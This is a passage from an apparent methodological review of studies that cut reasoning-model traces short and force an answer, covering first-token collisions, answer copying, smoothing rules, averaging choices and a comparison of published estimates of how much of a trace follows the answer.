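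### Judging an answer by its first token

Scoring one token works when every possible answer is one token long, as option letters usually are. Numbers often take more than one token, so Datta and colleagues kept only numeric questions whose correct answer is a single token.

That restriction applies to the correct answer but not to the wrong ones the model considers on the way. In an example from Scalena and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's final answer is 49, and its first token is 4. The same token begins 40, 44, 406 and 420, all of which were possible answers at an earlier cut. A program that checks only the first token would count the model's confidence in "4" as a sign that it had already settled on 49. Datta and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B. If it splits other numbers in the same way, the numeric questions they kept for it have one-digit answers, and a passing guess of 42 would have the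 same first token as a final answer of 4.

Scalena and colleagues call this a first-token collision. They decode whole answers to decide whether two are the same, but they measure confidence by the probability of the first token, so a collision still inflates the measured confidence. It affected about 9% of traces on average, and the rate varied widely with the task:

| Test set | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-14B |
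|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 10.9% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8% | 56.7% | 12.1% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 3.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 0.3% | 0% | 1.2% |

They discarded the affected traces, which for Gemma on AIME 2025 were 51 of 90. The remaining 39 are unlikely to be typical, because a trace that tries many numbers has more chances of a collision. Decoding the whole answer and comparing values avoids the problem when only the answer is needed, but a confidence measure should use the probability of the complete answer.

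Collisions, where different answers share a first token, make the answer look settled before it is. They show up as a run of cuts where the first token stays the same but the decoded answers differ, so even a study based on one-token scores should decode some answers in full.

### An ending the model would not have written

A model that ends its own trace usually leads up to the ending, perhaps with a last check or a summary. A forced answer lacks this lead-up and sometimes follows a sentence that starts a new approach. The answer can be worse than the one the same model would have given if it had planned to stop at that length. Scalena and colleagues call their cue a "soft intervention" because it pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have kept examining.

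Lorup has some evidence for the size of the effect. Concise-9B is Qwen3.5-9B trained further on its own shortest correct traces. On the 1,276 problems of the hard set, Concise-9B solved 64 more (five percentage points) than Qwen3.5-9B did when Lorup forced it to answer at the lengths where Concise-9B stopped. An adjustment based on further samples from Qwen3.5-9B reduced the gap to 45 problems. The forced ending doesn't explain the whole gap, because the training also changed what the model writes before it stops. Still, a forced answer probably understates what a model can do in a given number of tokens.

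Unfamiliar text can also lower accuracy by itself. In a separate test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether extra computing time alone would help the model. It did not, and on two tasks accuracy dropped slightly as the rows got longer, perhaps because the model had never seen such text in training. An odd cue is the same kind of disturbance, though much smaller.

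When the cue causes wrong answers, correct readouts appear late, and the measured share of the trace after the answer first appears is too low. This effect is visible at the end of the trace, where the model has finished reasoning and should be able to answer easily. If the forced answer there differs from the natural reply, the cue is the most likely reason.

### Copying the last answer stated

Suppose a trace is cut right after "so the answer is 15". If the model is then forced to answer and gives 15, its reasoning may support that answer, or it may only be repeating the last answer in the trace. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that repetition can account for most of what some experiments measure.

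Garcia used corruption studies, a method related to truncation in which researchers damage part of a worked solution and check whether the model still answers correctly. The solutions came from the GSM8K test set rather than from a model, and they typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia changed operators and numbers in the last third of each solution and gave it to Qwen 2.5-3B, accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. Most of this drop came from the answer line, so it doesn't show that the last third contains the essential reasoning. When he removed only that line and repeated the experiment on matched problems, damaging the last third lowered accuracy by four points, from 96% to 92%.

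He also tested the two explanations against each other by giving models a correct solution that ends with a wrong answer. A model that follows the reasoning should ignore the last line. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, and at 7 billion parameters their accuracy fell to or near zero. Larger models followed it less often, with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) doing so 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%. On 60 artificial problems whose solutions never restate the answer at the end, the pattern reversed, and damaging the first third lowered accuracy by 77 points.

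These results apply to truncation with some caution, because Garcia's models read solutions that someone else had written, and a model may treat its own trace differently. But a readout also requires a model to read a text and answer immediately, and many of the open models in truncation studies have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, a range in which Garcia found everything from near-total copying to almost none. Copying may also affect Lanham and colleagues' early test. In their printed example, the reasoning ends by naming the correct option, so some of the late agreement between forced and final answers on AQuA may come from that last sentence.

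Copying distorts a trace of readouts in two ways. It can make the forced answer jump to a candidate that the model mentions and immediately rejects, which adds changes that are weak evidence about the state of the reasoning. Copying may cause some of the brief flips in Datta and colleagues' data, though they attribute the flips to small fluctuations and sensitivity to nearby text. It can also hold the forced answer steady after the model has stated it and begun to doubt it, which hides the doubt and makes the answer look settled too soon.

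Copying cannot explain a forced answer that has not yet appeared in the trace. Early readouts are therefore less prone to this problem than late ones, provided that someone checks that the answer is absent from the prefix (and from the question, for multiple choice).

Garcia also probed the models while they were generating and found that fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early. He concludes that the models work through the steps as they write them, then follow the stated answer when they read the finished text. By contrast, Datta and colleagues found that about half of multiple-choice answers never changed from token zero. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, since a model can guess one of four options correctly a quarter of the time, while Garcia's problems mostly have numerical answers. On Datta and colleagues' own numeric questions, the forced answer never changed in 18–31%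 of traces from the Qwen3 models and in about 8–10% of those from gpt-oss-20b. The remaining gap may come from the models or from the definition of "fixed early". Either way, an early-commitment rate measured on one kind of question should not be applied to another.

To test for copying, researchers can take traces cut just after a stated answer, delete the statement, and force the answer again. If the answer changes, the statement was producing the original forced answer. The edited trace is not exactly what the model wrote, so the test is best run on a sample and reported beside the main result.

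### Checks to run before trusting the readouts

**Cut at zero.** This readout measures how many questions the model answers correctly without any trace. Garcia makes it the first requirement of his protocol for corruption studies, arguing that if accuracy with the reasoning barely exceeds accuracy from the question alone, the experiment cannot show which part of the reasoning matters. A truncation study should report the number of questions that pass at zero as a finding in itself, and give the share after, calculated both with and without those questions.

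A forced answer after the full trace should match the natural reply. Guan and colleagues report accuracy separately for natural replies and for forced answers at the end of the trace. When the two answers differ, the result depends on which one is the reference. Suppose that in 4 traces out of 100, the forced answer settles halfway through but differs from the natural reply at the end. If the natural reply is the reference, these four never settle and count as having nothing after the answer, which lowers the average share of the trace after the answer by two points. They settle normally if the forced answer is the reference, but then the result doesn't show the disagreement. A disagreement rate of a few percent is tolerable if the report states it. At 20%, the forced answers reflect the cue as much as the model.

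Repeating the readouts on a few hundred traces with a second cue, such as "Final Answer:" in place of a full sentence with an opened box, tests whether the results depend on the cue's wording. Accuracy may hardly change while the settling point moves by thousands of tokens, so the comparison should cover the settling point as well as the answers. Garcia used greedy decoding throughout and lists sensitivity to prompt wording as an open question.

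Researchers should cap the reply at a length that fits the longest legitimate answer and record how many replies hit the cap. Scalena and colleagues count a reply with no recognisable answer as no guess. That is sensible when the model has not settled on an answer, but it would also mark a correct, long-winded reply as a failure. Raising the cap on a sample shows which is happening. If accuracy at early cuts rises with the cap, the model is using the extra tokens to reason.

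### Which models the method can measure

The method requires the raw trace and control of the text the model continues from. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has both. The method works on a hosted copy only if the service lets the caller write the beginning of the model's turn, including the closing marker.

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI see at most a summary of the trace. Cutting the summary short would not help, because the model did not reason in that text and a point in the summary has no exact counterpart in the trace. The companies can run the experiment, and nearly all of Lanham's team worked at Anthropic, but outsiders depend on what the companies publish.

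If researchers can read a model's trace but cannot make the model continue from a prefix they choose, they can only search the text for the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking through its API, which was enough to study the text and to train another model on it. To cut those traces short and force an answer, they would also have needed Gemini to continue from a prefix they chose.

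An outsider can still ask a closed model to think briefly or at length and compare the accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues tested such instructions as an alternative to budget forcing. But each instruction produces a new trace, so the comparison shows how accuracy varies with length across traces, not where the answer appeared in any one of them.

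## From forced answers to a position and a share of tokens

Cutting a trace at n + 1 places gives a series of forced answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes from the question alone and Aₙ from the whole trace. Let Tᵢ be the number of trace tokens before cut i. Then

share after cut i = 1 − Tᵢ / Tₙ

and the measurement comes down to choosing i. Researchers use several rules for this. The invented 1,000-token trace has the correct answer 12, and its forced answers at every hundredth token were 7, 9, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 and 12. On that one trace, the rules give anything from 10% to 80%:

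| Rule | Needs a reference solution | Token | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct readout | yes | 200 | 80% |
| Earliest cut with the highest accuracy | yes | 200 | 80% |
| Largest jump in confidence (with the confidences supposed below) | no | 200 | 80% |
| Last answer switch | no | 700 | 30% |
| Settling point | no | 700 | 30% |
| Last answer switch after smoothing | no | 900 | 10% |

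### Available and stable

The first correct readout is the smallest i for which Aᵢ matches the reference. At that point the right answer is available, meaning that the model would give it if stopped there. The answer becomes stable only at the settling point, after which no later cut changes it. The two points can be far apart. Suppose a model would give the right sum if stopped before any reasoning, a wrong partial result if stopped partway, and the right sum again near the end. The first correct readout is then at token zero, with 100% of the tokens after it, while the settling point has almost none after it.

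Luck also affects the first correct readout. A model that guesses evenly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if its guesses at different cuts were independent, at least one of the first five would be right 76% of the time. Neighbouring guesses usually agree, so the real figure is lower. Still, each extra cut gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so adding cuts can move the first correct readout earlier but never later.

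### The last switch and the settling point

Datta and colleagues define the last switch as

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

and the tokens after it as Tₙ − T₍t*₊₁₎. The "+1" is there because t* is the last cut with the old answer. In the invented trace, t* is the cut at token 600, where the model still answers 15, and the new answer first shows at 700, so 300 tokens come after it. Measuring from t* itself would give 400. If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention, and the whole trace counts as coming after.

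Lorup instead compares the readouts with the trace's final answer. If the last readout differs from that answer, or there are no readouts, the settling point is the end of the trace.

On the invented trace, both rules pick token 700. If the model's natural reply had been 15, Lorup's point would move to the end of the trace and the other would stay at token 700.

### Smoothing

A single stray readout near the end can make the result of either rule misleading. Suppose the forced answer became 12 at token 200 and stayed there, except for one 15 at token 900. The last switch is then at token 1,000 and the share of tokens after it is 0%, although eight of the nine readouts from token 200 onwards are 12.

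Fine grids make this much worse. Suppose a trace has 800 sentence-level readouts, its answer settles halfway, and each later readout has a 1% chance of being stray. On average, only about 97 readouts follow the last stray one, so the measured share of the trace after the answer settles falls from 50% to 12%. With seven readouts per 16,000-token trace, the same 1% chance would disturb about 3% of traces.

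To suppress such flips, Datta and colleagues use a rule they call hold-for-k. The smoothed answer changes to Aᵢ only if the last k readouts, including the current one, all equal Aᵢ. Otherwise it keeps its previous value. With k = 3, and starting from the first forced answer, the invented trace becomes:

| Cut at token | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
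| Forced answer | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Smoothed answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |

Smoothing reduces the four switches to two and moves the last one from token 700 to token 900, which cuts the share of tokens after it from 30% to 10%. In the example with the stray 15, smoothing raises that share from 0% to 60%, because the smoothed answer becomes 12 at token 400 and the stray answer no longer changes it.

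Smoothing also had mixed effects in Datta and colleagues' results with Qwen3-4B. It raised the average share of tokens after the switch from 42.6% to 51.8% on numeric questions and lowered it from 64.7% to 44.7% on search queries. The search traces average only about 230 tokens, so waiting a few sentences probably takes up a large part of each trace. Some of the change comes from averaging over a different set of traces, since smoothing leaves fewer traces with a switch and the averages seem to cover only those.

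The delay exists because hold-for-k uses only the answers so far, so that it can run while the model is still writing. A measurement made afterwards can avoid the delay by dating the switch to the start of the qualifying run of three identical answers, which puts it back at 700.

Smoothing can also make the series end on an answer that differs from the model's. If the invented trace had stopped at token 800, its smoothed series would end at 15 although the model answered 12, and stopping at the last smoothed switch would change the answer. The formula doesn't check for this, so anyone using it should compare the last smoothed answer with the model's final answer.

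Because k counts readouts, the number of tokens it covers depends on the grid. Three readouts span about 40 tokens with a cut after every 20-token sentence, and 4,096 tokens on Lorup's grid. Datta and colleagues count a change as a brief flip if the old answer returns after at most three readouts. By that definition, the invented trace's switch to 15 is a brief flip, though it lasts 300 tokens. With sentence-level cuts, it would cover about 15 readouts and count as a real change of answer.

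### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues look at confidence. Their pᵢ is the probability of the most likely next token after the answer cue at cut i, and the commitment boundary is the cut where it rises most:

i* = the i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They also set a threshold halfway between the first and last confidence, τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀), and use it to label every cut. At or below τ, the cut counts as having no guess. Above τ, the forced answer counts as the final guess if it matches the trace's final answer and as a "mid-guess" if it doesn't.

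Every trace has a largest jump, even if confidence rises evenly, so the rule is informative only when one jump is much larger than the rest. Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The invented trace has no confidences, so suppose these:

| Cut at token | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
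| Forced answer | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Confidence | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The largest jump is at token 200, so 80% of the trace comes after the boundary, and the threshold is 0.575. Confidence stays above the threshold from token 200 to the end, yet the answer changes twice, because pᵢ is the confidence in whichever answer currently leads. Scalena and colleagues report that confidence stayed above the threshold after the boundary in all their traces, but this alone doesn't show that the answer stayed the same. Their labels are better evidence that it did, since nearly all the cuts after the boundary on MATH-500 were final guesses. On new data, I would still check that the forced answer at the boundary matches the final one and count how often it changes afterwards.

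They report the position as i*/n, which counts sentences, but describe it as a share of tokens. The two agree only if sentences average about the same length before and after the boundary. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences and the boundary is at the 40th. If the first 40 average 30 tokens and the other 60 average 15, then 60% of the sentences come after the boundary but only 43% of the tokens.

### The best cut, and how much of it is luck

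Guan and colleagues sample 16 answers at each cut and let P(k) be the fraction that are correct. Their reference point k* is the earliest cut at which P reaches its highest value. Two measures follow:

- Overthinking Ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n), where L(k) is the number of trace tokens before cut k
- Accuracy Degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

The invented trace has one answer per cut, so P is either 0 or 1 and k* is the first correct readout. Its Overthinking Ratio is 80%, and its Accuracy Degradation is zero because it ends with the correct answer.

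One answer can change the ratio a lot. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct at every cut from token 200 to the end, so k* is at token 200 and the ratio is 80%. If all 16 are correct at the last cut instead, k* moves to the end and the ratio drops to zero.

A trace that gives no correct answer at any cut has a flat curve at zero, which reaches its highest value at the first cut. Its Overthinking Ratio is therefore 100%, the same as for a trace that is right from the start. If a model fails 30 questions out of 100 at every cut and reaches its best accuracy halfway through on the other 70, its average Overthinking Ratio is 65%. Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiency has the same weakness, since an unsolved problem scores zero.

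The ratio also leaves out any reasoning that moves from the trace into the reply. Guan and colleagues allow forced answers of up to 4,096 tokens and prompt the model to reason step by step on mathematics problems, so a forced answer can contain a lot of reasoning.

Choosing the highest of many noisy values also makes the best cut look better than it is. Suppose a trace has 31 cuts, roughly what a 7,700-token trace gets under this protocol, and the true accuracy is 70% at every one of them. Further thinking neither helps nor hurts, so the true Accuracy Degradation is zero. But with 16 answers per cut, the number correct varies around 11.2. If the cuts are independent, the highest of the 31 counts averages 14.6, or 91%, while the last cut averages 70%. The measured Accuracy Degradation is therefore about 21 points, all of it chance. (These figures come from the binomial distribution, not from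 any experiment.)

In the same example, the Overthinking Ratio is wrong in the other direction. A flat curve is at its highest from the first cut, so the true ratio is 100%, but chance puts k* about 38% of the way through, so the measured ratio is 62%. With four answers per cut, the figures would be 30 points and 89%.

Guan and colleagues test for part of this. They recomputed both measures from random subsets of their 16 answers:

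| Answers per cut | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking Ratio | 74.7% | 69.1% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy Degradation (points) | 11.1 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Same k* as with 16 answers | 52% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

Both measures fall as the number of answers rises, as in the calculation, and they are still falling at 16. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that 16 answers may not be enough to identify the true best cut, but they don't correct for this. Their 95% intervals, such as 8.4 to 9.7 points for the average Accuracy Degradation, leave out this noise because they keep the 16 answers at each cut fixed. Guan and colleagues also split the traces into blocks of about 128 and 512 tokens but sampled no new answers at those cuts, so the effect of the number of cuts is unknown.

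The bias in their data must be well below 21 points, because the average they measured is only 9. On many traces, the answers at a cut are probably nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so chance has little effect. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the 9 points is real.

A simple way to correct the accuracy figure is to choose the cut using eight of the answers, then compare that cut with the end of the trace using the other eight. In the flat example, the difference would then average zero. This doesn't correct the position of k*. For that, it would be better to take the earliest cut within a stated margin of the best one and show how the result changes with the margin.

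### Averaging over traces

Suppose 90% of the tokens in a 1,000-token trace come after the answer, compared with 20% in a 20,000-token trace. The mean of the two shares is 55%, but pooling the tokens gives 4,900 out of 21,000, or 23%. The pooled figure is the one to use for costs because it is the share of the bill that goes to tokens after the answer. The mean of the shares describes the average trace, counting each trace equally regardless of length.

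Lorup pools tokens across traces and also reports the median position at which the answer settles. For Qwen3.5-9B on the hard set, 54% of all tokens come after the settling point, compared with 65% in the median trace. Guan and colleagues average the ratios over the traces of each question, then over the questions in each test set, and then across test sets and models with equal weight. Their AIME set has 90 questions and MATH500 has 500, so one AIME question counts more than five times as much as one MATH500 question. Scalena and colleagues also use each trace's relative position.

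Datta and colleagues do not say which average they use, but their AIME 2026 results suggest a mean of ratios. The average number of tokens after the last switch is 660 (16.4%) before smoothing and 1,654 (32.9%) after it. The share of traces with no switch is 27.2% both times, so smoothing didn't change which traces have one. If the percentages were pooled shares, dividing the tokens by the percentage would give the same average trace length both times, but it gives about 4,000 tokens before smoothing and 5,000 after.

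### Traces too short for the grid

Lorup takes the first readout at token 2,048 and none within 1,024 tokens of the end, so traces shorter than 3,072 tokens have no readout. Lorup counts these traces as having nothing after the answer. They make up 402 of the 3,551 traces from Qwen3.5-9B (11%) and 822 of those from Concise-9B (23%), the model trained to think more briefly.

The effect of these traces depends on how the shares are averaged. Because the traces are short, they hold less than 3% of Qwen3.5-9B's tokens and less than 9% of Concise-9B's, so they can lower the pooled shares by no more than that. In a mean of ratios, their zeros could lower the result by up to 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 23 for Concise-9B, and much of the apparent difference between the two models could come from the grid. Lorup acknowledges that the grid affects the two models differently and repeats one comparison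 on the 1,818 problems where both traces finished naturally and ran to at least 4,096 tokens. In that comparison, the share of Concise-9B's savings that comes from after the settling point rises from 86% to 93%.

Longer traces have a related problem. Lorup takes no readout at token zero, so an answer the model could give from the question alone counts as fixed at token 2,048 at the earliest. In a 4,000-token trace, the share of tokens after that point can't exceed 49%. Datta and colleagues' grid starts at zero, so it would give the same trace 100%.

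### Traces left out of the average

Scalena and colleagues discard traces on questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions without reasoning and reaches the boundary halfway through the trace on the other 50. Discarding the first 50 traces lowers the average share of tokens after the boundary from 75% to 50%.

The filter also removes more from easy test sets than from hard ones. Guan and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, which Scalena and colleagues also use, answers correctly at the zero cut 67% of the time on MATH500, 37% on GPQA-Diamond and 10% on three years of AIME. Scalena and colleagues' cue leaves almost no room to work in the reply, so fewer answers would be right under it, but the order of the test sets is probably the same. Comparing filtered results across test sets therefore compares a small part of MATH500 with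 most of AIME. Scalena and colleagues say their filters favour problems where the reasoning contributes.

Datta and colleagues' average share of tokens after the answer must exclude traces whose answer never switches. By their formula, such a trace has 100% of its tokens after the answer. On tool selection with Qwen3-4B, 97.7% of traces never switch, but the reported average is 41.3%, which can only come from the other 2.3%. On multiple-choice questions, 58.6% of the same model's traces never switch, and the reported average is 35.7%. If that figure is a mean of per-trace ratios, including the traces that never switch raises it to about 73%.

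Dropping unfinished traces can distort a comparison between models. Dalton compares accuracy with and without written reasoning only on problems where both responses finish within 2,048 tokens. That leaves 383 problems for the earliest of three training versions and 291 for the last, so the versions are scored on different sets of problems.

### What to report

Someone who publishes a share of tokens after the answer should state:

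- the rule that picks the point, and whether the "final answer" is the natural reply or the forced answer at the end;
- where the cuts fall, including whether there is one at token zero and how close the last one comes to the end;
- the number of answers per cut, whether the model sampled them, and the longest reply allowed;
- any smoothing, with k, and whether the switch dates from the start or the end of the run;
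- whether the share counts tokens or sentences, and whether it is pooled or a mean of ratios, with the weights;
- how many traces were dropped and why;
- what share the average assigns to traces with no readout, no switch, no correct answer or no natural ending;
- for a rule that picks a maximum, the result on answers that played no part in the choice.

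## How much of a trace follows the answer

When researchers cut the traces of open-weight models short and force the models to answer, they usually find that between a third and four fifths of the text comes after the final answer first appears. The figure varies with the model and the questions, and at least as much with the rules for choosing the point where the answer appears and for averaging over traces.

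### Four kinds of question

Datta and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 questions with a numeric answer, 1,000 tasks in which the model writes a search query and 1,000 in which it picks a software tool. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of its trace and counted the tokens after the answer last changed. Their percentages seem to cover only traces whose answer changed at least once, so the last column below adds the other traces back, counting all their tokens as coming after the answer. That column is calculated from the published figures and assumes they are means of per-trace shares. The table shows gpt-oss-20b at two of its settings for how much to reason.

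| Questions | Model | Answer never changes | Share after last switch | Share with never-changing traces added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 35.7% | 73% |
| Multiple choice | gpt-oss-20b, medium | 50.3% | 35.7% | 68% |
| Multiple choice | gpt-oss-20b, high | 56.1% | 47.0% | 77% |
| Numeric | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 42.6% | 54% |
| Numeric | gpt-oss-20b, medium | 8.0% | 25.4% | 31% |
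| Numeric | gpt-oss-20b, high | 9.9% | 39.5% | 45% |
| Search query | Qwen3-4B | 53.5% | 64.7% | 84% |
| Search query | gpt-oss-20b, medium | 88.4% | 15.5% | 90% |
| Search query | gpt-oss-20b, high | 74.7% | 19.4% | 80% |
| Tool choice | Qwen3-4B | 97.7% | 41.3% | 99% |
| Tool choice | gpt-oss-20b, medium | 93.0% | 49.6% | 96% |
| Tool choice | gpt-oss-20b, high | 87.3% | 53.1% | 94% |

Including traces in which the answer never changes can reverse a comparison. In the published figures, which exclude them, Qwen3-4B writes a larger share of its trace after the answer on numeric questions (43%) than on multiple choice (36%). With all traces included, the share is 54% on numeric questions and 73% on multiple choice. The lowest published share in the table, 15.5% for gpt-oss-20b on search queries, becomes one of the highest, because the query never changed in 88% of those traces.

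Changes in the search queries are also partly noise. The model samples each forced query, so two queries from nearly the same prefix can differ by chance. At high effort, smoothing raises the proportion of gpt-oss-20b traces with no change from 75% to 97%.

Higher reasoning effort adds text mostly after the answer. On numeric questions, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 307 tokens after the last switch at medium effort and 824 at high effort, and the share of the trace after that point rose from 25% to 40%. On multiple choice, the number of tokens after the last switch doubled and the share rose from 36% to 47%. Model size has a less consistent effect. Across the four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, the share rose from 43% to 51% on numeric questions, fell from 65% to 45% on search queries, and stayed between 35% and 40% on multiple choice.

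Datta and colleagues report that for Qwen3-4B the answer changes on only 32% of questions, and that 760 tokens follow the last switch on average. Both figures depend on the mix of tasks and are close to averages of the smoothed results. If all 3,500 questions count equally, the answer changes on 31% of them after smoothing and 37% before it. Without the tool questions, the unsmoothed figure is 51%, and on numeric questions alone it is 81%. The 760 tokens seem to be the unweighted average of the four task averages. One of those, 856 tokens for tool choice, would then come from about a dozen traces, since only 1.2% of the 1,000 tool-choice traces still had a change after smoothing.

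They also ran the measurement on three harder sets: GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level academic questions.

| Test set | Accuracy | Answer never changes | Share after last switch | Share after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% | 67.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% | 32.9% |

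Datta and colleagues report these results as "32%–67%", which comes from the smoothed column. Without smoothing, the range is 16–50%, or 39–70% with the never-changing traces added. The highest share is on Humanity's Last Exam, where 95% of the answers are wrong. The model has usually settled on a wrong answer there, so a large share after the last switch doesn't mean that it has solved the problem and is checking its work.

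### One model on 3,551 problems

In a single-author preprint, Lorup studied one base model, Qwen3.5-9B, more closely. The model wrote one trace for each of 1,276 hard problems and 2,275 broader ones, and Lorup pooled the tokens within each set. On the hard set, the average trace had 7,379 thinking tokens before the settling point and 8,677 after it, so 54% came after. On the broader set, the averages were 3,880 and 6,849, or 64% after. The 95% interval for the hard set is 51.9% to 56.2%, so random variation in which problems were chosen adds little uncertainty.

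In half of all traces, the answer settled within the first 36% of the thinking. It settled before the end in 88% of the traces on the hard set and 83% on the broader one. The remaining traces include the short ones that had no readout.

The share also depends on how the trace ended:

| Trace outcome | Hard set | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with a right answer | 65% | 67% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 59% | 59% |
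| Reached the 32K-token limit | 36% | 53% |

On the hard set, the 213 traces that reached the token limit are a sixth of the traces but contain about a third of the tokens. Without them, the pooled share would be about 63% instead of 54%. The 54% therefore depends on Lorup's token limit as well as the model, because a different limit would change both the number of cut-off traces and the length of each.

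### Reading and forcing on the same traces

Lorup also searched the text of the same traces for an explicit statement of the final answer that no later statement contradicted. The table shows the results alongside the readouts for Qwen3.5-9B and the briefer Concise-9B. Only Concise-9B has readouts on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test.

| Set | Model | Traces with such a statement before the end | Share after it (text) | Share after settling point (readouts) |
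|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Qwen3.5-9B | 50% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| Hard | Concise-9B | 30% | 4.5% | 41.0% |
| Broader | Qwen3.5-9B | 59% | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Broader | Concise-9B | 39% | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Concise-9B | 44% | 6.5% | 48.2% |

Forcing puts six to nine times as many tokens after the answer as reading does. Missing statements explain only part of this gap. On the hard set, half of Qwen3.5-9B's traces have no lasting statement before the end and count as zero. If the other half contain half the tokens, about 16% of their text comes after the statement, still far below the 54% measured by forcing.

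On the hard set, 95% of the readouts taken after the model states its conclusion match the final answer, so the two methods agree from that point on. But 76% of the readouts taken before the statement also match, so the statement usually comes later than the first matching readout.

No constant factor converts figures from reading into figures from forcing. Lorup's search accepts only conclusions that last, whereas Chen and colleagues counted the first correct solution in the text, which puts roughly 44% of QwQ's tokens on MATH500 after the answer, after correcting for accuracy. Chang and colleagues looked for the first sentence that contains the final answer and found about 40%. A text search that accepts early mentions can therefore give figures close to those from forcing, and most of the sixfold gap seems to come from which statements count as the answer.

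### Where confidence jumps

Scalena and colleagues located the commitment boundary, the sentence at which the model's confidence in its forced answer rises most, in traces from three models on four test sets. For Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, 77–87% of the trace often came after the boundary, compared with 32–57% for gpt-oss-20b. Across all models and test sets, the boundary fell on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. The researchers conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on the task.

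The difference between these two models is large, and the ranges don't overlap. But model families differ in several ways, including how much they write. The share rises when gpt-oss-20b reasons with more effort, and it is lower in Concise-9B than in the more verbose model it came from. So verbosity could explain some of the gap between Gemma and gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues did not vary verbosity, and they ran gpt-oss-20b only at medium effort. The filters also affect the two models unequally. On AIME 2025, they removed more than half of Gemma's traces for first-token collisions, but under 1% of gpt-oss-20b's.

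### Other measurements by forcing

Brown and colleagues sampled 500 traces from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. In 87.8% of them, the model reached a correct answer before the end and kept it at every later readout. In those traces, the first readout of that lasting answer came at a median of 21.1% of the trace's length, so a median of 79% of the trace followed it. They report similar patterns for Qwen3-8B and for Nemotron, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

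Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after they had "already reached" the final answer. That wording describes when the answer first appears, not when it stops changing. In any one trace, the share of tokens after the answer first appears is at least as large as the share after it settles. Yet these figures are lower than Lorup's 54–64%, which are measured from the settling point, so the differences in models, problems and averaging must outweigh the difference in definition.

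*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) gives an earlier estimate. On mathematics tasks, the models it tested typically converged on the final answer after 60% of the reasoning steps. The remaining 40% of the steps may not be 40% of the tokens.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a simpler test that cuts every trace at the same fractions. The full traces averaged about 2,391 tokens per problem. Given only the first three quarters of each trace, the models lost almost no accuracy. Given only the first quarter, they still solved nearly half of the problems they had originally solved.

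The large loss from stopping every trace at a quarter of its length is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result that a median of 79% of the trace follows the answer. About 44% of Qwen3-4B's traces (half of 87.8%) had a lasting correct answer by 21% of their length, and most of the others did not.

Some of the surviving answers may also depend partly on reasoning after the cut. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* reports that keeping a quarter of the trace lowers token use "to about 75% of the original". Unless the paper meant "by about 75%", the models wrote some 1,200 tokens after the cut. The cue stated that there was enough information for a final answer but did not open an answer box, so the models could continue reasoning.

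### The figures side by side

The rows below measure different things and can't be ranked against one another. The last column gives the main reason in each case.

| Study | Models and problems | Where the answer "appears" | Share after | What limits comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Five open models, four kinds of question | Last answer switch (forced) | 16–65% | Seems to leave out traces whose answer never changes |
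| Datta and colleagues | Three harder sets | Last answer switch (forced) | 16–50% | Same; smoothing raises it to 33–67% |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B, hard and broader sets | Settling point (forced) | 54%, 64% | Pools tokens, so long traces weigh most; short traces count as zero |
| Lorup | Same traces | First lasting explicit statement (text) | 8%, 10% | Traces without an early statement count as zero |
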